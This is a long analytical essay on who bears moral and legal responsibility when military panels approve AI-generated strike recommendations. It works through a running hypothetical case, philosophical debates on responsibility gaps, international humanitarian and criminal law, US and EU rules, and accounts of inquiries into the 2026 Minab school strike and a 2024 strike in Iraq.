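Philosophers have also argued about votes taken condition by condition, in which a panel can approve a strike that all its members oppose. Philip Pettit thinks such a vote can leave nobody responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have voted no on every condition, including those she believed were met. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte 2021) shows that if members may vote untruthfully like this, someone is always responsible under the usual rule that every condition must pass. Some less common rules can still leave nobody responsible, but only if a yes on the same condition can count for the strike in some cases and against it in others. Pettit's worry is reasonable, because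 an officer should not have to misreport who is in a building to stop a strike she opposes. The separate final vote recommended earlier lets members oppose the strike honestly.

### Whether the decision was the panel's own

Even a panel member who voted freely may not have made the judgements behind the strike. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser 2024) separates three questions that people often confuse: who is to blame, who can explain and justify the decision, and whose values it expresses. The third question concerns *attributability*. An *attributability gap* arises when a tool significantly influences a decision through values that its user has never endorsed.

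Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. Susan cares about specialist skills, team spirit and a balance between men and women, and the software weighs these in a way she does not fully understand. If she follows its recommendation, she has technically made the decision, but it is less hers than if she had understood and accepted the weighting. This holds even if the software made no factual mistake and its weighting happened to match her values, because she did not know what that weighting was.

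A targeting system contains similar judgements. Whoever chose the lower threshold in the earlier example judged that finding 400 more combatants was worth wrongly flagging 882 more civilians. If nobody told Ruth which threshold applied, her careful vote helped carry out a judgement she might have rejected.

Zeiser's remedies include showing users which values are built into a tool, so that they can endorse or reject them, and letting users adjust those values. A panel that approves its own threshold has both remedies. He also considers limiting the tool to descriptions and leaving all the value judgements to people, but he warns that even descriptions depend on choices about what to measure and how to collect the data. Even if a system only labels buildings "occupied" or "empty", someone must still decide how much evidence of life is enough to call a building occupied.

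For military panels, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because officers routinely carry out policies that someone else chose. If a general set the threshold, an inquiry can attribute that judgement to the general. It is harder to attribute the judgement when a system learns from past decisions, like the medical software in Zeiser's paper that recommends treatments by predicting what other physicians would do. A targeting system trained in the same way on old approvals might reproduce a trade-off between combatants and civilians that no one ever stated and that neither the general nor the panel endorsed.

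Zeiser treats attributability, or whether a decision is a person's own, as a matter of degree, and a decision that is not fully a person's own does not excuse carelessness. Ines knew even less than Ruth about the judgements in the recommendation because she never looked for them, but she can still be to blame for negligence. Marek may have voted against his own values as well as his suspicion, but he chose to vote that way.

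### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes after the autopilot disconnected, and much less on how automation had left pilots with little practice at handling such a moment.

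Sparrow argued that it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for a target that a machine chose. *The decision no one authored*, a self-published essay, makes a similar point about people who approve machine output. It argues that tracing an outcome to a person does not show that she made the judgement behind it, and that blaming her anyway may be scapegoating.

A panel can take blame that belongs to whoever set the threshold, the deadline and the number of strikes. An investigator can test for this by asking whether a conscientious person in the member's position could have found the mistake. In Ruth's position they could not have, but in Marek's they could, because he had the memory that should have prompted a check.

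How much Ines is to blame depends on how long she had to review each file. If she had twenty minutes and spent them on her phone, it is fair to blame her. If her panel had two minutes, whoever set that pace made proper review impossible. She could still have refused to approve files she had no time to read. But if the others would have approved them anyway and her commander punished refusals, most of the blame belongs to her superiors.

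Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that nobody is held to account. In the polemical article *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) argues that responsibility for strikes on machine-generated targets is split among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, and that perhaps none of them fully owns the decision. He regards this as a means of evasion. Sharing a decision is not in itself evasion, but an organisation makes evasion easy if it never records who chose which setting.

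### "People chose to use the system"

Several philosophers deny that machines create a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that being in command can itself make a superior responsible. This argument is stronger for a panel, because its machine cannot attack until people approve. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke likewise uses the military hierarchy to distribute responsibility.

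These replies make it hard to claim that nobody is responsible simply because software was involved. Somebody bought the system, somebody set its threshold and somebody decided that a yes vote was enough. But choosing to take a risk makes a person blameworthy only if the risk was unjustified or the person handled it badly. Ruth agreed to sit on a panel that would sometimes make mistakes, and a surgeon similarly agrees to perform operations that some patients will not survive. Neither is to blame for every death that follows. (Ruth may not have had much choice about joining the panel either, since armed forces assign people to their posts.)

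Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, and when one is inappropriate another may still be available. For example, we can ask Ruth to explain herself without blaming her. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that writers in this debate often mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow mainly asks whether anyone can deserve punishment, while others ask who has to explain and justify what happened. Some of the disagreement disappears once they say which they mean.

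Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asked why a responsibility gap would be so bad if there were one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. War has always included deaths for which nobody deserved blame, and Sparrow allows for accidents. He objects to means of fighting that *typically* leave nobody responsible. A weapons programme that regularly killed civilians, always through mistakes that no individual could have prevented, would fit that description even with a panel.

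In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose closing the gap by agreement. A person of sufficiently high standing would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The victims' relatives would then have someone to confront, and a general who had signed would have a strong reason to ask about error rates. But signing a document cannot make anyone guilty of Marek's silence. A person can take on the duty to answer for someone else's fault, and perhaps the penalty, but the other person is still at fault.

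### The group itself

The group itself may be to blame when no member deserves the whole blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can be responsible in their own right. In Pettit's account, a responsible agent faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand which is better, and can act on that understanding. An organisation with settled ways of forming judgements and carrying them out can meet these conditions, and its judgements may differ from those of every member.

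An armed force meets these conditions more easily than the five people who happened to be on duty. It chose the threshold and the survey, and it could have noticed that two agencies were relying on the same old data. It will still exist next year, so it can learn from the case. A panel that keeps the same members and procedures for months might also meet them, but one that meets for a single shift has little identity beyond its members.

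Group responsibility explains how the error could be blameworthy even if all five members were as careful as Ruth. Perhaps each analyst reasonably trusted the next, and nobody had the job of tracing where reports came from, though the force should have given it to someone.

Braham and van Hees object that it is difficult to treat a group as something distinct from its members. They also repeat an older worry that blame passed from a group to its members will fall on them regardless of what each of them did. That would be unfair to Ruth, but it does not have to happen. A force can be at fault without everyone in it being at fault, and finding the force at fault does not excuse Marek.

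Pettit replies, in a passage quoted by Duijf and Van De Putte, that if groups escape being held responsible, "the door will open to abuses". People could arrange their work so that harm always came from the organisation and never from anyone in it. The opposite abuse is just as likely, since a force that accepts blame as an institution may use its apology to avoid asking who set the deadline. An inquiry should therefore look for both abuses.

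### Blame, explanation and repair

The accounts above conflict less if we separate the questions of blame, explanation and repair. The answers below seem the most defensible for the running case.

| | Blame | Explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | For approving without reading, unless her workload made reading impossible | She can only repeat that the system recommended the strike | An apology and an honest account |
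| Marek | For ignoring a specific danger, and so for the deaths | He can explain his vote, but not justify it | An apology and an honest account |
| Ruth | None | She can show what she checked and why it convinced her | An honest account |
| The armed force | For letting two reports from one survey pass as independent | It must say why it chose these settings and data | Compensation, a public correction and a remedy for the fault |

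There is no gap in blame in this case, because Marek, the armed force and probably Ines all did something blameworthy. A gap would appear only if everybody had acted reasonably, including the people who chose the threshold and the data. The earlier example shows how that can happen. Even with independent members, the two-objection rule let through 9 wrong strikes for every 1,000 recommendations. Nobody could have identified those nine beforehand, and perhaps no member was careless about any of them.

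But whoever approved that procedure could have predicted roughly how many there would be, and has to justify accepting them, for instance by showing that blocking more strikes would have cost more lives. Nobody is to blame for the nine if that justification is good, but if it is bad, the person who approved the procedure is to blame for all of them, though the panel members may not be. A gap in blame can therefore remain, but it is much narrower than Matthias and Sparrow feared, and people can easily mistake a failure to investigate the settings for a real gap.

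Even when every member of a panel is partly responsible, their combined responsibility may also seem too small for the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses this problem in disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill. If five officers were each slightly careless and a family died, the blame the officers deserve may add up to much less than the relatives think somebody should bear. Blaming the officers more than they deserve to make up the difference would be unfair.

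A gap in explanation is more likely. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened. If all five members had behaved like Ines, and the system had produced a score without recording what raised it, nobody could have told the relatives why the person was killed. Schmidt argues in *That wasn't me!* that people who understand the reasons behind an automated recommendation can be held accountable for following it. Explaining the recommendation would also help relatives and investigators, provided the panel recorded its own reasons too.

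This gap is also easier to prevent. An armed force can refuse to use a score that nobody can explain and require the written reasons recommended earlier. If it does neither, the people who made that choice are to blame for leaving the relatives without an answer. Secrecy is a separate problem, because a force that withholds its reasons still has an explanation to give.

The duty to repair depends least on fault. Matthias observed that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. A state that fights with a system known to make mistakes can pay for those mistakes in the same way, and it has a stronger reason to, because it chose the risk and the victims did not. It owes the family compensation whether or not it can blame Marek. It also owes them a public statement that the dead were not militants, because its software had labelled their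 home a headquarters.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. He thought the driver would and should feel something that a bystander would not, and he called this *agent-regret*. Ruth might reasonably feel it too, and want to tell the family what she checked. Her superiors should not treat her regret as a confession, and she should not have to pay compensation or lose her post for an error she could not have found. She can respond by helping the investigators find out how the same survey reached her twice.

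## Who is answerable in law

If a prosecutor investigated the strike on the compound, Ruth would face no legal risk. Ines would probably avoid a war-crimes conviction, and Marek might too. The law of war imposes a demanding duty to check a target before attacking it, but the corresponding crimes mostly require that the accused knew the truth about the target, and people who relied on a machine usually did not.

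### What attackers must do first

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate.

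Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state. The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

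Lawyers apply these rules according to what attackers could reasonably have known at the time, so the deaths in the compound do not by themselves prove a breach. A strike that happened to kill only militants may still have breached Article 57 if nobody verified the target.

Many states define *feasible* as practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Finding a newer image is feasible when the target is a walled compound that will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be when a rocket crew is about to fire.

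Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The Protocol gives no percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt is enough, since some nearly always remains. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, a recommendation alone left a 38 per cent chance that the person was a civilian. Killing someone on that basis would be very hard to defend.

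### Whether ratifying can count as verifying

If a panel approved a recommendation without checking it, the armed force could still defend the panel by showing that someone else had verified the target. Article 57 does not require everyone who approves a strike to repeat the check, and commanders have always relied on their staff. If an analyst checked the compound against a recent image the day before, the attack may satisfy the duty to verify. But the panel's approval would not be evidence of that check, so an inquiry would have to find the analyst who made it.

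The force might instead claim that the machine did the verifying, since Article 57 does not mention humans. A system that compares drone footage with intercepted calls does test one source against another. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters expect such systems to make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. But the force cannot show that the comparison verified anything unless it has measured how often the system is wrong in the place where it is fighting. In the running case, two reports agreed because both came from the same outdated survey.

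Sari (2026), writing about autonomous weapons, argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object selected and lasts until that target has been identified, so nobody can fully discharge it just by activating a weapon. If the same reasoning holds for recommendations, a panel that approves a threshold or a list has not yet verified any individual target, and an analyst's check of a building two years ago may also be worth little if families have since moved in.

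*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) observes that legal writing about verification with these systems has concentrated on the human operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases. That leaves out the commander who decided how much time they would have. The panels in the earlier example had 7.2 minutes for each recommendation, so their members can truthfully say that a longer check was not feasible for them. The commander could have made a longer check feasible by sending them fewer files. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so he has to explain the pace. He may have a good explanation when a target is urgent, but he would still have to give one for this compound.

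*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported Israeli practice and argues that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. It also argues that cognitive bias, system error and speed all weaken oversight. Much of the public evidence about what Israeli reviewers did is anonymous and disputed, so the paper is stronger as an argument about how the law can fail than as proof that particular strikes were unlawful.

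A panel's approval of a machine's recommendation does not by itself satisfy the duty to verify a target, though other people's work may. Failing to verify breaches the law of war, but neither Protocol I nor the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes that failure alone a war crime. To convict someone, a prosecutor has to show what that person knew or intended.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

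The ICC's treaty, the Rome Statute, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if nobody dies. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that the Statute punishes the conduct itself, whereas the parallel crime in Protocol I requires death or serious injury. The outcome of a trial over the compound would therefore depend on what the accused believed about the people inside.

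Article 30 of the Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. She knows of a circumstance, such as the presence of families, if she is aware that it exists. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in the Katanga case that *recklessness*, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, does not meet this standard. Nor does *dolus eventualis*, a similar concept in continental European law that means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it.

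Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental element. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Even an unreasonable belief that the compound was a headquarters would therefore protect a panel member, if the judges thought it was genuine.

Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully" to define its most serious crimes. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. A national court that follows it can convict someone who saw a real chance that the target was civilian and went ahead anyway.

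Honest reliance on a machine tends to defeat a charge under either standard. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) writes that the responsibility gap arises both when an algorithm carries out the unlawful act and when a human does so while relying on one. In both cases there may be nobody with the guilty mind the crime requires.

Marta Bo examined whether a lower standard would close the gap. Accepting recklessness or dolus eventualis would cover some people who knowingly risk killing civilians. But *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the Asser Institute's summary of her article, says this would still be insufficient in most situations where humans and machines work as a team, because automation changes the conditions in which people think. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a reviewer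 with strong automation bias may not notice one, so greater trust in the machine weakens the case against her.

A prosecutor could answer that Ines knew she had not opened the file, and that if she also knew the system made mistakes and her job was to catch them, she consciously took the risk that this recommendation was wrong. Her lawyer would reply that every soldier knows intelligence is sometimes wrong, and that recklessness requires a reason to doubt this particular target. Skitka's students had also been told that their aid could fail, and many still believed its individual instructions.

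The prosecutor's argument gets stronger with each recommendation Ines approves without reading. Suppose 8 per cent of recommendations are wrong, as at the higher threshold, and she has approved 50 this way. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 50 was wrong is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. She can be almost certain that she has voted at least once to attack a civilian, even though she doesn't know which recommendations were wrong.

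Ines could be nearly certain that some strike would go wrong, but that is not awareness that a particular strike will go wrong "in the ordinary course of events". Prosecutors charge particular attacks, and the risk she knew about for the compound was still 8 per cent. If near-certainty about some strike were enough, every commander in a long war would meet the test. Ines differs from a careful commander because she deliberately skipped a check she could have made. That is a good reason to call her reckless, but it does not give her the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

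### Charges against each person in the running case

The table gives the likely results for a state that has joined both treaties, assuming that the commander ordered the strike after the vote.

| Person | Under the Rome Statute | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Conviction unlikely | Arguable, because she chose not to check |
| Marek | Unlikely, unless his memory amounted to knowledge | The strongest case on the panel |
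| Ruth | No crime | No crime |
| Commander | Only if he knew the target was civilian | Possible if he knew that members approved unread files |
| Officer who set the threshold | Unlikely | Possible if he knew that nobody was checking the results |
| Developer | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless she hid a known fault |

#### The panel members

A prosecutor would also have to show that voting counts as taking part in the crime. If the panel makes the decision, its members might be joint perpetrators. ICC judges have required each joint perpetrator to make an essential contribution, one without which the crime would have failed. After a 5 to 0 vote under majority rule, every member could repeat Marek's argument that a single vote changed nothing, though a court might look at the members' roles rather than count votes. Members who only advise a commander could at most be accomplices, and the Statute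 requires someone who aids a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it.

Unlike Ines, Marek had a reason to doubt this particular target. His half-memory of children falls short of the awareness that Article 30 requires. Some lawyers would treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, but the Statute contains no such rule. If recklessness is enough, he is in serious trouble, and the main evidence against him may be his own honest answer to the investigator. A state that wants the families to learn what happened could keep safety interviews separate from criminal ones, as air-accident investigators do.

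Ines is easier to prosecute under ordinary military law. An American service member commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty that she knew or reasonably should have known she had, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what she believed about the target. The penalties are far lower than for a war crime. The prosecutor must also identify a specific duty, which is a practical reason to issue a written order that members must open the original image before they vote.

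#### The commander

Under the rule of *command responsibility* in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is much easier than proving that he knew, so the article seems well suited to prosecuting one who ran a careless panel.

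But Article 28 applies only if the commander's subordinates committed a crime. "Rethinking SLIC" makes this point about autonomous weapons, which cannot have a guilty mind and so may leave a commander with no crime to answer for. The same can happen with five human subordinates. If they all honestly believed the system, none of them committed the underlying crime, and the commander is not liable under Article 28 however negligently he supervised them.

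The commander's position is much worse if a new image reaches him while he can still recall the aircraft, because he then knows about the families and must cancel the strike. Bo asks, in work described in the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon during an unlawful attack can itself be a war crime. One obstacle, according to Opinio Juris, is that guilt through inaction seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. That description fits the crimes in Protocol I but not those in the Rome Statute. However, the commander who ordered the strike has done more than fail to act, so a court might treat the order and the failure to cancel it as a single course of conduct.

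#### The officer who set the threshold and the developer

The officer who chose the lower threshold may have known that 980 of the 2,580 people it flagged would be civilians. That is far more specific than knowing that wars involve mistakes. His best defence is that he expected the panel to remove the civilians. The reviewers can say that they expected him to have chosen a reliable setting. If both are telling the truth, neither intended to attack a civilian.

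That defence weakens if the officer has seen an exercise report showing that the panel catches only 40 per cent of the errors planted to test it. Testing creates evidence against the people who receive the results, so a legal standard that depends on actual knowledge gives them a reason not to test. Governments can remove much of that incentive by making regular tests compulsory, because an officer without results would then have broken a rule.

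A developer is further from the strike and may have finished work before the war began. Selling a system with a known error rate is not a war crime. Hiding a serious fault from the buyer could be fraud, and it might support a charge of complicity in the unlikely case that the developer wanted civilians to die. Civil claims are difficult too. A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives American military contractors a defence against claims over a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

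### The state

Under both Article 91 of Protocol I and customary law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This is especially useful when a mistake has several small causes. An old survey, an untraced report, an unread file and Marek's silence might not make anyone guilty of a crime, but they are all the conduct of one state, and together they are good evidence that it did not do everything feasible to verify the compound.

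State responsibility does not cover every mistaken strike. If everyone involved took all feasible precautions, the state did not breach Article 57, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can breach the rule of distinction. Morally, the state should still pay the victims' families, but the law of war might not oblige it to.

Enforcing the law is harder. Foreign states usually have immunity from lawsuits over acts of war, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to that court over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

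### American rules and their reach

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which may find and rank targets for an operator to choose from. It applies only to weapon systems, so separate software like Maven, which nominates a target for people to assign to an aircraft, seems to fall outside it unless the Pentagon counts the software as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would require a new definition.

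In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text is less strict. It permits weapons that attack without human approval of each target, though senior officials usually have to give such weapons an additional review first.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if it compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

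The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish the text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the future arrangement applied to strikes, a panel could authorise a strike by not objecting, whereas now it does so by voting.

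In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House passed its own version of the bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest over the Iran war, and it had not moved since, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

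Companies can also set limits by contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) identifies the central issue as who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits. A strike that a panel approved without reading the file would not obviously have crossed either of Anthropic's limits, because the weapon would not have been fully autonomous.

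### International rules

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers decision-support systems and says that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but it is not legally binding and does not require a panel to prove that the training worked.

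The UN talks could produce binding rules, but only for autonomous weapons. They take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. Its expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Anews reported that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal status.

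The review conference in Geneva that November left this status open. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. As a compromise, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, Anews reports.

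Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover panels. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues for a new protocol but defines these weapons by the absence of human intervention, so a government could try to escape the rules by adding someone who approves every target within seconds. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying what an approval must involve to count as human intervention. Dorsey and Bo argue that regulators should look beyond autonomous weapons and address decision-support systems directly.

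### Civilian law that looks behind the signature

European data-protection law has already dealt with a similar evasion. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based *solely* on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained only the general method and argued that the bank had made the decision.

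In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank might be unable to give one.

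On that test, the recommendation in the running case looks very much like the decision, since all five members cited it as a reason for their votes. A similar military rule would put duties on whoever runs the system and sets its threshold, even when someone else signs the approval. Courts would also have to ask what the approver looked at, because frequent agreement with a score, as in the Wisconsin bail cases, does not prove deference.

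Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard their outputs and stop them. It specifically requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Some of these systems identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

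The word "separately" matters for the same reason that independence matters on a five-member panel. If each person catches 60 per cent of false matches, the rate used earlier, two independent checks would catch 84 per cent. That would fall to 42 per cent if both people deferred to the machine on the same half of cases.

These duties are not yet in force. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not require the second check when an army uses face-matching software to choose whom to strike. If the army lends that software to the police, the Act applies to how the police use it.

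## What inquiries into wrongful strikes have found

A court can apply these rules only if someone can establish what the people who approved a strike knew and did. That is an inquiry's job, and the armed force that carried out the strike usually runs the inquiry.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The most detailed count comes from the prosecutor in Minab, who in April listed 156 dead: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Iranian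 officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, and the US government had confirmed no figure at that point (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American intelligence still classified it as military. Satellite images show that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

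The American military therefore had a correct note about the site for years, but kept it where the people choosing targets would not see it. They entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes, which had taken hours in earlier wars. Specialists in civilian harm never reviewed the site, they said. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team of specialists from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve the team. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear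 whether one would have caught the mistake.

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. These staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. This looks like an error of omission. Maven's maker, Palantir, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir thought was the government's job. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

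This evidence supports only a limited claim about AI. Unnamed officials say an unpublished inquiry identified over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. The false classification was years old, and no public finding attributes it to an algorithm. No one has shown that reviewers working without Maven would have noticed the school. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* give similar accounts, but their agreement adds little because both rely on Bloomberg's reporting, which the Los Angeles Times account also closely matches.

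A second inquiry, by a UN fact-finding mission, published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The mission said the failure to verify the school as a target "went beyond negligence", which matters because ordinary negligence is not enough for a war crime. But "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report is not binding.

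In March Hegseth announced the American investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, and said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. By September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

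Central Command has still not published its report, even though the elections have passed, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed the same article on 22 November, adds that the Pentagon had not said what caused the strike. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days to release it once it is complete, so the department could postpone the deadline by calling the investigation unfinished.

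The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike or announced any punishment. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to his cuts in civilian protection. The resolution was aimed at the person who set the conditions for the review rather than at anyone who approved the target.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

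On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. His brother had to identify his remains.

That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped find targets for the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. According to BNN Bloomberg, she said AI had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

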